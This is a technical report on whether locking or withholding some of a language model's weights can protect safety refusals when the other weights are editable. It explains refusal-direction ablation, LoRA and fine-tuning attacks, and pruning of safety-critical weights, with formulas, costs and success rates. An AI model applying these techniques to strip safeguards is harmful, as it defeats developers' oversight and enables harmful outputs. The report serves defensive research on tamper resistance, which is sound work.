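# Can protecting a subset of weights secure a model whose other weights are editable?

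## What it means to protect part of a model

A large language model predicts text using numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and anyone who can change them can change how it behaves. A developer worried about misuse or competitors can keep all the weights on its own servers, but then nobody else can run the model on private data or study its internals. Partial protection is a compromise in which the developer keeps some of the weights fixed, hard to retrain or secret (the *protected part*) and accepts that other people can change the rest (the *editable part*). Whether this works depends on how much an attacker can do with the editable part alone.

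### Inside the file

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Leading models had more than a trillion weights by September 2025, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025).

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two modules. The attention module moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, then works on each token separately. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, write one layer as two lines:

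Z = X + Attention(Norm(X))

X′ = Z + MLP(Norm(Z))

X holds the token vectors that enter the layer, X′ holds the ones that leave, and Norm is a rescaling step. The plus signs mean that each module adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The running total is the *residual stream*, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. A layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, and what it writes stays there until a later layer removes it. Multiplying the writing matrix of an early layer by the reading matrix of a late one gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between.

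Protecting one module's weights and releasing the others guarantees only that the protected module will produce the same output for the same input. Edits before the module change its input, and edits after it change what the network does with its output. An editable module can also write a vector that cancels what the protected one wrote.

Whole modules don't divide neatly by task either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models of two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they identified the most important attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) and MLP blocks, then switched them off. Under one method of identifying components, switching off a task's own components reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another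 task's components did. Under a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The sets selected for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, though individual neurons inside the MLPs were much more specific to a task. None of the six tasks was refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusal depends on modules of its own, but it is a reason to doubt that a developer can protect one behaviour by locking a single module.

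### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pre-training trains the network on an enormous body of text and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from several earlier studies, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Post-training is far smaller and turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. It includes safety training, in which the developer rewards responses that people approve of and penalises the others until the model declines, for example, requests for help with a weapon.

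Safety training of this kind leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset, rarely alters the model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. The developer uses fine-tuning to install refusals, and an attacker can use it to remove them, which is called a *fine-tuning attack*. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which collects several early results, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues did similar damage to open models with roughly a hundred examples. Lermen's group used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original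 matrix unchanged and learns a small correction to add to it. Refusal ablation needs no training, since it removes from the network a direction associated with refusing.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's owner doesn't need to see the teacher's weights, so distillation matters to anyone trying to keep a model proprietary.

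### Four kinds of protection, and who enforces them

*Freezing* excludes chosen weights from updates during fine-tuning. Whoever runs the training code enforces it. The point is easy to see in the formal definition of tamper resistance in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). An attack protocol A there specifies which parameters are trainable, the optimiser, the step-size rule and any random sampling. Resistance is the number of updates the attack needs:

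τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the set of weights after t updates, L is the loss on the attacker's data (lower means the attack has worked better), E averages over the randomness of the attack, and ε is the level that counts as success. If the attack never reaches that level, τ is infinite. In a fine-tuning service, the provider chooses which parameters are trainable and so controls part of A. Once attackers have the file, they control all of A and can turn the freeze off. Freezing therefore constrains an attacker only where the provider runs the training or where hardware blocks writes to the frozen weights. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety training, as Qi and colleagues showed in another result collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, so freezing can still help honest users who have the whole file avoid doing this by accident.

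Someone with the whole file has many other options. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists fine-tuning, steering (pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), direct editing, pruning, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation, merging with another model and inserting backdoors. According to the framework, off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range. Filters that run beside the model are even weaker, because the user can leave them out.

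*Hardening* alters the released weights so that retraining them takes more resources or works less well. After release, the protection depends entirely on the weights themselves, and the attacker has unlimited time to work on them. Sakamoto and colleagues, who call the idea model locking, assume an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works and lacks only some private information used in building it. They also assume that the attacker has far less compute than it would take to pre-train or distil an equivalent model, because no hardening can stop someone who can produce a replacement. Casper and colleagues likewise hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. The natural measure of hardening is therefore adaptation cost, meaning the resources an attacker needs to retrain the model.

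*Withholding* means that the developer releases the model without some of its weights and keeps those weights on its own servers, behind ordinary security. Of the four methods, only withholding gives the attacker nothing to edit or inspect in the protected part. It also defeats some of the purpose of open release. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to schemes that hold parameters back. The paper instead proposes publishing every weight and keeping secret only a short key that rearranges about 5% of them.

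*Secure hardware* withholds weights in products that have to run on the customer's premises. The device holds the protected weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Protection then depends on the chip and its manufacturer. The owner still has physical access to the device and controls everything outside the TEE.

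### Three things an attacker might want

The word "secure" hides a question about what the attacker is after, and there are three quite different answers.

One kind of attacker wants to remove refusals from a model that already has the knowledge to answer. For example, if a model was pre-trained on thousands of virology papers and then trained to decline certain questions about them, the attacker doesn't need to teach it any virology. Researchers usually measure this attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers afterwards.

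Another attacker wants to teach the model something it lacks. If the developer removed virology papers before pre-training, stripping out refusals yields a model that will answer virology questions but knows little about the subject, so the attacker must supply data and train the model on it. Success here is measured by a test of the subject. ASR can mislead, because a model may answer every question and get them all wrong. Removing data does seem to help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which filtering biohazard text out of pre-training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material by fine-tuning as post-training defences did. But Casper and colleagues report that while filtering out whole fields of science or engineering gives durable protection, filtering aimed at simpler tendencies,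 such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. They also report that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective.

The third attacker wants a copy of a proprietary model and may have no interest in harmful requests. They could steal the weights or distill the model, which Sakamoto and colleagues point out requires only its outputs. They estimate that distilling a comparable model costs the same order of magnitude as pre-training one. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to produce a highly capable student. These findings probably differ because a student that is already pre-trained can learn a skill from a few examples, whereas rebuilding a whole model from scratch requires as much computing as pre-training one.

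Protection against one of these attackers may do nothing against another. TAR and SEAM, two methods for hardening open-weight models, were designed on the assumption that an attacker would have to teach the model harmful capabilities by fine-tuning it. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals can instead use refusal ablation or prefilling (writing the opening words of the model's answer for it). *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody had previously tested the two defences against either technique. Similarly, keeping a layer secret may hinder someone trying to copy the model, but it won't hinder someone removing refusals that depend on layers they can edit.

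### Four settings

What the attacker can see, change and ask varies with how the model reaches them.

In a fine-tuning service, the customer sends data and the provider does the training. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* page describes a narrow version of this. The customer supplies a data file, picks a training method, and may set the batch size, learning-rate multiplier and number of passes through the data. OpenAI keeps the weights and returns the name of a new model. Withholding the weights has not kept refusals safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which the same fine-tuning attack worked on the open-weight Llama-2 and on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

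OpenAI is winding the service down. It closed fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Other services are growing. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one where customers write their own training loop and loss function while the company runs the chips and stores the results. The models it names are open-weight, which limits what a freeze could achieve, because a customer who disliked the freeze could download the same model and train it elsewhere.

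In a full open-weight release, the developer publishes all of the model's weights, as Thinking Machines Lab recently did with the 975-billion-parameter *Inkling* (2026). In a partial release, the developer publishes most of the weights and may offer to run the rest remotely. A device with a sealed component contains the complete model, with the protected part inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

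| Setting | What the attacker sees | What the attacker edits | What the attacker can query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Outputs and training statistics, no weights | Weights the provider leaves trainable, and only through the service | The tuned model, on the provider's servers |
| Full open-weight release | Every weight and every intermediate value | Every weight and the surrounding code | The whole model, offline and without limit |
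| Release with parts missing | The released weights, plus whatever passes to and from a remotely run part | The released weights | The whole model only if the developer runs the missing part |
| Device with a sealed component | Weights outside the seal and, unless the design disguises it, the traffic across its boundary | Weights outside the seal | The whole model, for as long as the device runs |

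The last column matters most for copying, since every query can become training data for a student model. A developer that runs the missing part on its own servers can count requests, slow them down or cut a customer off. But the owner of a sealed device can query it continuously, and the developer will not know unless the hardware counts the queries.

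## What refusal ablation, fine-tuning and LoRA change in a network

Locking a few matrices stops an attack only if the attacker has to change those matrices. Refusal ablation, fine-tuning and LoRA all change a model's weights, but they differ in how many weights they change and in how much freedom the attacker has to choose which ones, and partial protection has to remove that freedom.

### The refusal direction

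In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the residual-stream vectors that each set produced. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The refusal direction is the direction of the difference between the two averages.

Imagine a residual stream with two numbers per token instead of several thousand. Suppose harmless requests average (0, 3) and harmful ones average (5, 3). The difference is (5, 0), so the refusal direction r̂, scaled to length one, is (1, 0). Ablation removes whatever part of a vector x lies along r̂:

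x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The product r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along r̂. For x = (5, 3) it is 5, so x′ = (5, 3) − 5 × (1, 0) = (0, 3). The subtraction sets the first number, which led to a refusal, to 0 and leaves the second, which holds everything else about the request, unchanged.

Before this edit, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterwards, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction to the residual stream instead made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

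On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 79%. The edited Llama-2 7B had an ASR of 23% with its default system prompt and 80% without it. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. Anyone who has the weights can leave it out, so the higher figure is more relevant for an open-weight model. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model is under $5.

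The edit did little other damage. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model family, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. TruthfulQA asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models learn to refuse.

### Which weights write the direction

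An attacker who has the file can build the same change into the weights. Only some matrices write to the residual stream: the embedding that turns each token into its first vector, the positional embedding in models that have one, the output matrix of every attention module and the output matrix of every MLP. The edit to each of them is

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

after which the matrix can no longer produce any output along r̂. The matrices that read from the stream stay as they were.

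Arditi and colleagues prove that editing the weights this way is equivalent to ablating the activations, but the proof assumes that the attacker has edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with any output biases. If the developer has locked one of those matrices, it can still write along the refusal direction r̂. Because the residual stream is a sum, whether that contribution is enough to restore refusals depends on the rest of the network.

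To see why, suppose the harmful request's vector of (5, 3) in the toy network is the sum of four parts. The embedding writes (0, 1), an early attention module writes (3, 0), a middle MLP writes (4, 1) and a late MLP writes (−2, 1). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2.5. Removing the attention module's contribution along r̂ lowers the first number from 5 to 2, and removing the middle MLP's lowers it to 1. An attacker who can edit neither can change the first number the late MLP writes from −2 to −5, which also lowers the total to 2. Each of these edits is enough to stop the refusal, so locking one of the three modules still leaves the attacker two others to edit.

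The sums are only an illustration, because real modules respond to what earlier modules wrote and refusal doesn't have such a sharp threshold. But real networks also have parts that push in both directions. *SLDR* (2026), which proposes a method for restoring safety after a malicious fine-tune, reports that scaling up some layers makes the model refuse more, while scaling up others makes it refuse less. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues measured how much each attention head writes along the refusal direction and studied the eight largest contributors. A string of nonsense text, appended to a harmful request to get around the refusal, drew these heads' attention away from the request and suppressed what they wrote, without changing any weights.

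*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* applies ablation to the output matrices of only one layer at a time. On the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised ASR on AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, from 5% to 97%. It also worked to varying degrees on models that developers had hardened against fine-tuning. The test tried 96 variants (32 layers at three strengths) and counted a request as answered if any variant succeeded, so the 97% overstates what any one edit can do. Each successful variant still left the output matrices of the other 31 layers unchanged.

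### One direction or several

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main later challenges to the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which any direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, which they read at the user's instruction, and for refusal, which they read just after it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

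*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, a lack of ability or an overly vague request. Each kind has its own direction. Steering a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing more harmless ones. Ablation, however, leaves several refusal components in place.

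The attack still works despite these later findings. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and an attacker needs only one direction whose removal makes the model answer enough of the requests it would otherwise refuse. The findings do make defense harder for anyone who hopes to find a single refusal direction and protect the weights that write it. If many directions can control refusal, different sets of weights may be able to switch it off.

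### What a fine-tuning attack leaves alone

An attacker can fine-tune a model using only examples of the behaviour they want, without first finding a direction as ablation requires. Training computes how the loss would change with each trainable weight, then adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the loss. The attacker doesn't have to know where refusal is, because these updates change whichever trainable weights affect it.

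Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six safety-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. Before fine-tuning, each model coherently refused at least 91% of AdvBench requests. Afterwards, none refused more than 6%.

After the attack, the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on each model before the attack and applied it unchanged afterwards. In 72 tests, its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was between 0.75 and 0.995. Some of this reflects vocabulary, since a classifier that looked only at which words a request contained scored about 0.84. The probe also did nearly as well on three base models without safety training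 (0.91 to 0.94) as on their safety-trained versions (0.95 to 0.98). Models seem to learn the distinction in pre-training and how to respond to it in safety training.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports a similar result from two probes on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the probe that detected whether a request was harmful still scored 0.98, but accuracy fell sharply for the probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or comply.

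So an attacker who wants to remove refusals has little to change. The attack can leave the model's ability to recognise a harmful request intact and only has to break the link between recognising the request and refusing it. The toy example suggests that this link can be broken in many places.

### The arithmetic of LoRA

Most fine-tuning attacks in this literature use low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a way to cut the cost of customising large models. Full fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is as large as W. LoRA requires the change to be a product of two thin matrices:

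W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number that the user picks. Only A and B receive updates. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant.)

A 4096 by 4096 matrix W has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072 entries, or 0.78% as many. The low rank restricts the adapter's contribution to the output to combinations of the same 16 directions for every input, but the adapter can still make large changes along those directions.

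Hu and colleagues used LoRA at rank 4 on two attention matrices per layer to adapt GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This shrank the file they had to store from 350 GB to 35 MB and cut memory use during training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. After training, the user can add BA into W to get an ordinary weight matrix that runs at the ordinary speed.

LoRA leaves the stored numbers in W unchanged, but the model now computes with W + BA, so the matrix's function changes. Descriptions of LoRA usually call W "frozen", which can mislead anyone thinking about protection. A fine-tuning service that keeps the original weights fixed but lets customers attach adapters to all of them hasn't protected any of them. To protect a module, the provider has to keep adapters off it as well as keep its weights fixed.

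The ablation edit subtracts r̂(r̂ᵀW), a column multiplied by a row, so it is equivalent to a rank-1 LoRA adapter with B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many as the matrix, and the attacker calculates them instead of learning them. A cap on adapter rank therefore can't rule out refusal removal, because rank 1, the lowest possible, is enough.

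### Attention or MLP?

Each layer in a model like Llama 3 has seven matrices that can have adapters: the query, key, value and output matrices in attention, and the up, gate and down matrices in the MLP. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention and left the MLP for later work. Many users did the same, though adapting all seven matrices is now common. If effective fine-tuning required changing one of the two modules, a defender could lock that module and release the other.

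Studies disagree on whether LoRA adapters work better on attention or MLP layers. *PLoP* (2025), which proposes a way to choose where adapters go, cites earlier studies that favoured attention, others that favoured the MLP, and one that found the better choice depended on the model and the task. Schulman later carefully compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B and a larger Qwen3 model. Adapters on attention alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP alone, even when both had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters didn't improve results further.

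Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, found the opposite in two small hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent modules that carry a running summary from one token to the next. After training on maths problems, Falcon-H1-0.5B scored 55.5% on GSM8K with adapters on attention alone, 50.8% with adapters on the MLP alone and 50.4% with adapters everywhere. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, attention led the MLP by only 1.5 points. The test had between 128 and 256 questions, so this is a difference of two to four questions in a single training run. The Falcon gap is stronger evidence, but it may not hold in large models built only from attention and MLP modules.

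Both placements improved the model in both studies. This matters more to a defender than which placement worked better, because an attacker can still train one module if the developer locks the other.

Locking a module also doesn't stop it from contributing to an attack. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes models with adapters only on the query, key and value matrices, so training left the MLPs unchanged. Interventions on each module's output in turn attributed 58.4% of the measured effect of fine-tuning to the MLPs and 41.6% to attention. The adapted attention modules changed the residual stream, which the unchanged MLPs then processed.

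Most of these studies trained models on maths, code or general instructions, but the closest evidence on refusal suggests that removing refusals works similarly. Lee and colleagues removed refusals from four models with short fine-tunes that adapted only attention. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) studies the reverse, adding refusals to a reasoning model. Adapters on the MLPs alone gave about the same balance of safety and reasoning ability as adapters on both attention and the MLPs. Adapting only the MLP's up matrix was often enough, and adapting only the middle layers worked nearly as well as adapting all of them. If changing MLP weights alone can add refusals, it can probably remove them too, though the experiment didn't test this.

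### How small an edit can be

Researchers knew that useful fine-tuning could be very small before LoRA existed. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, z is a short list of trainable numbers and P is a fixed random rule that spreads those numbers over the entire network. They then looked for the shortest list that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, and called its length the *intrinsic dimension* of the task. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, 207 numbers were enough for a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

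*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which keeps fixed pieces of each weight matrix and trains only a few numbers that control how those pieces combine. Many modules can share the same numbers. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%.

That headline result slightly overstates the method's effect. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before training, so some of the jump probably depends on how they ran the test. The average over six maths benchmarks may be a fairer measure. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning. The 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which is still a remarkable share.

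Training 13 numbers worked that well only with reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked examples reached 83% on GSM8K. Schulman gives a reason to expect such a gap, which is that a reward shows only whether an answer was right, about one bit of information, whereas a worked example contains information in every token. The model answered maths problems 320,000 times in one of Schulman's experiments, so it had at most about 320,000 bits to absorb, while even a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning in the reinforcement learning runs, but LoRA learned less efficiently on supervised datasets too large for the adapter to hold.

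Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge needed for the maths problems and that training changed only the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. Removing refusals from a model that already has the relevant knowledge is a similar task, so tiny edits should work there too. Teaching the model a subject that its developer kept out of pre-training requires storing new facts, which 13 numbers can't hold. Limiting the number of trainable parameters might therefore slow down an attacker who wants to add a new capability but barely hinder one who wants to remove refusals.

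But a small edit isn't necessarily local. Aghajanyan and colleagues spread their 207 numbers across the whole network, and TinyLoRA spreads its 13 across many modules. Locking most of those modules would block most of the changes these numbers make. Neither experiment shows what so few numbers could do if they could change only one layer.

In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) confined the edit to one matrix. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the training signal reaches each matrix. The signal peaked sharply at a single MLP down matrix near the bottom of the network, in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B and layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the peak stayed at the same matrix across four datasets. They then trained one adapter on that matrix and left all other weights unchanged. On Llama this meant training 1.2 million parameters instead of 168 million.

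The single adapter averaged 61.8% on six general benchmarks, and ordinary LoRA averaged 58.2%. But Llama averaged 61.0% without fine-tuning, so the single adapter's lead came mainly from forgetting less. The tests on which training clearly helped are better evidence of how much one matrix can learn. On competition maths problems, Llama went from 43.2% to 48.2% with the single adapter and to 48.4% with ordinary LoRA. On a coding test, both raised its score from 56.7% to 65.9%.

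Locking that one matrix would leave an attacker plenty of other places where a single adapter works. Zhang and colleagues also tried single adapters in four other places, including attention matrices in layers 0, 1, 9 and 11. On an average of seven tests, the best of these scored 61.0% and the worst 55.8%, against 63.0% for the favoured matrix. All four still beat the untrained model on the competition maths problems.

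### Is any layer indispensable?

Studies that try to locate safety in a model tend to place it in the lower and middle layers. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, lists earlier results that placed it in layers 6 to 12, layers 8 to 11, around layer 10, or layers 0 to 12, depending on the model and method. Arditi and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction at a layer that ranged from 26% of the way up the network in Llama-2 70B to 78% in Qwen 72B.

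These methods are used to find layers where refusal is easy to detect or disturb, but a defender needs layers that an attacker must edit to succeed. The defender can test a set of layers by blocking edits to them and rerunning the attack on the rest.

Lee and colleagues trained each of their six models twice with some layers frozen. In the first run they froze the lower part of the network, up to about the depth at which they could restore refusals by copying in activations from the original model. In the second they froze the same number of layers at the top. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the attacker could train only the top 14 layers in the first run and only the bottom 14 in the second. Refusals fell to between 0% and 1% in both runs. Across all six models, no run left more than 7% of refusals intact.

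The two sets of trainable layers don't overlap in any of the models, so every layer was frozen in at least one successful attack. No single layer is therefore necessary for removing refusals by fine-tuning on 100 examples. In Yi-1.5-9B, which has 48 layers, training only the first eight or only the last eight was enough.

Freezing layers also changed where the attack disrupted refusal. In the unrestricted attack on Llama, copying the original model's activations into the attacked model began to restore refusals at layer 15. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack, refusals began to return at layer 27 or 28.

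Training the lower layers was more useful to the attacker than training the upper ones, though. Lee and colleagues also had Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judge the answers. When the attack could train only the upper layers of OLMo-2-13B, between 23% and 63% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 89% to 96% when it could train only the lower ones. Many of the remaining answers contained no recognisable refusal but gave a legal or ethical warning instead of help. *Efficient Jailbreaking of Large Models by Freeze Training* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that training only the first five layers removed refusals as often as LoRA on all layers, while training only the last five removed them less often. Locking the lower layers can therefore reduce the number of unsafe answers an attack produces, even though it doesn't preserve the refusals.

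Lee and colleagues also found that the damage from a single attack can be concentrated in a few components of the weight update. After the short attention-only fine-tunes, they split each update into rank-1 pieces. Deleting the two largest pieces restored refusals in all four models. But the repair failed on Llama when an attacker who knew about it spread the update over more pieces. Even if a defender finds that one attack relied on changes to a very small part of the network, the next attacker can change a different part.

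## Where refusal sits in the weights

Lee and colleagues removed refusals by training only a model's upper layers, and also by training only its lower ones, so their attacks didn't depend on any particular layer. Yet other researchers have found that refusals depend on very small parts of a model. If they remove 3% of the weights, or disable a single attention head, the model starts answering requests it used to refuse. Because of how researchers find these parts, a developer can't conclude that they are the ones to protect.

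### Scoring weights one at a time

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed the method that many later studies build on or use as a comparison. They searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat for weights that matter for refusing and for little else, starting with two sets of text. The safety set pairs 420 harmful requests from AdvBench with the model's own refusals. The utility set contains ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to safety.

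The aim is to estimate, for each weight, how much worse the model would predict those responses if that weight were zero. Testing billions of weights individually would take far too long, so Wei and colleagues approximate. The loss L is −log p(response | prompt), and its gradient ∂L/∂W measures how fast the loss changes as the weight W changes. Setting W to zero moves it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W. The SNIP score, which comes from research on shrinking networks, is the size of that change averaged over the dataset:

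I(W) = average of |W × ∂L/∂W|

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. The loss is more sensitive to a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.1, but that weight scores only 0.005 because removing it is a smaller change. The score is calculated for each weight separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when many weights are removed together.

A high score on the safety set doesn't make a weight specific to safety. A refusal is also a grammatical English sentence, and the model needs many of the same weights to write any sentence at all. Wei and colleagues therefore score every weight twice, once on each dataset, and subtract one list from the other:

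S(p, q) = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for utility)

They do this separately for each row of each matrix. Suppose a row has 1,000 weights and both p and q are 5, so each list has 50 weights. If 30 weights appear on both lists, the other 20 on the safety list are safety-critical, or 2% of the row. The best settings in the experiments were close to 5%.

### From weights to directions

The second method, ActSVD, looks for directions in a matrix's output. Wei and colleagues run the safety responses through the model and record what the matrix W produces. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in that output by how much of it lies along them. Let Πˢ be the projection onto the top safety directions and Πᵘ the projection onto the top utility directions. The part to remove is

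ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

Πˢ first keeps the part of the matrix's output that lies along the safety directions, and I − Πᵘ then removes any of that part that lies along the utility directions. The edited matrix is W − ΔW.

Refusal ablation has the same form. If Πˢ covers a single direction r̂ and there are no utility directions to preserve, the edited matrix is W − r̂(r̂ᵀW), which is the edit Arditi and colleagues make. They apply the same direction everywhere, whereas ActSVD finds new directions for each matrix.

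### What happened when the weights were gone

Removing less than 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat raised its attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%, whether the attacker used ordinary prompts, added an adversarial suffix, or changed how the model samples words. Average accuracy on six general tests started at 0.58 and stayed above 0.5. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, or about 2.5%, also worked. In one case, Wei and colleagues removed six safety directions while sparing 96 utility directions. ASR rose to 71% for ordinary prompts and 97% with a suffix, while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

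Guessing would average about 0.375 across the six tests, because three offer two possible answers and the others mostly offer four. A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 would therefore lose almost 40% of the model's margin over guessing. The six-direction edit is better evidence that refusals can be removed without losing the model's abilities.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, without excluding those that also mattered for utility, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the top safety direction from each matrix, also without this exclusion, lowered it to 0.38. Both are roughly what guessing would get. Refusals disappeared too, but the test counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish would also have counted.

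Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, were also a poor guide to which weights to remove. For more than half of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. Removing the heads with the most accurate probes reduced refusals less than removing the weights chosen by the subtraction method, at the same level of general accuracy. Much of the network contains information about harm, including parts that do little to produce a refusal.

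The top safety and utility weights overlapped less in the MLPs than in attention, so a developer choosing which weights to protect has a better chance of isolating safety in the MLPs. Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores made the model slightly more resistant to some attacks, which suggests that some of these weights reduce refusal. *SLDR* points out that earlier methods for locating safety layers didn't explicitly record whether a layer increases or reduces refusal.

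Wei and colleagues studied one family of models from 2023, but researchers still use their framework. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) applies it to models that run on users' devices, to narrow down which weights to examine in its analysis of hardware faults.

### Larger pieces: units, heads and layers

A single weight is an awkward thing to protect, since the 3% are scattered through every matrix. Several studies have looked for larger pieces.

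In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) scored whole neurons and channels, which are the rows and columns of weight matrices. A unit scores highly on a dataset if its activity varies a lot and large weights pass that activity on. They used pruning tests and the difference between each unit's safety and utility scores to sort units into four groups: exclusive safety units, exclusive utility units, complex units that serve both, and redundant units that serve neither.

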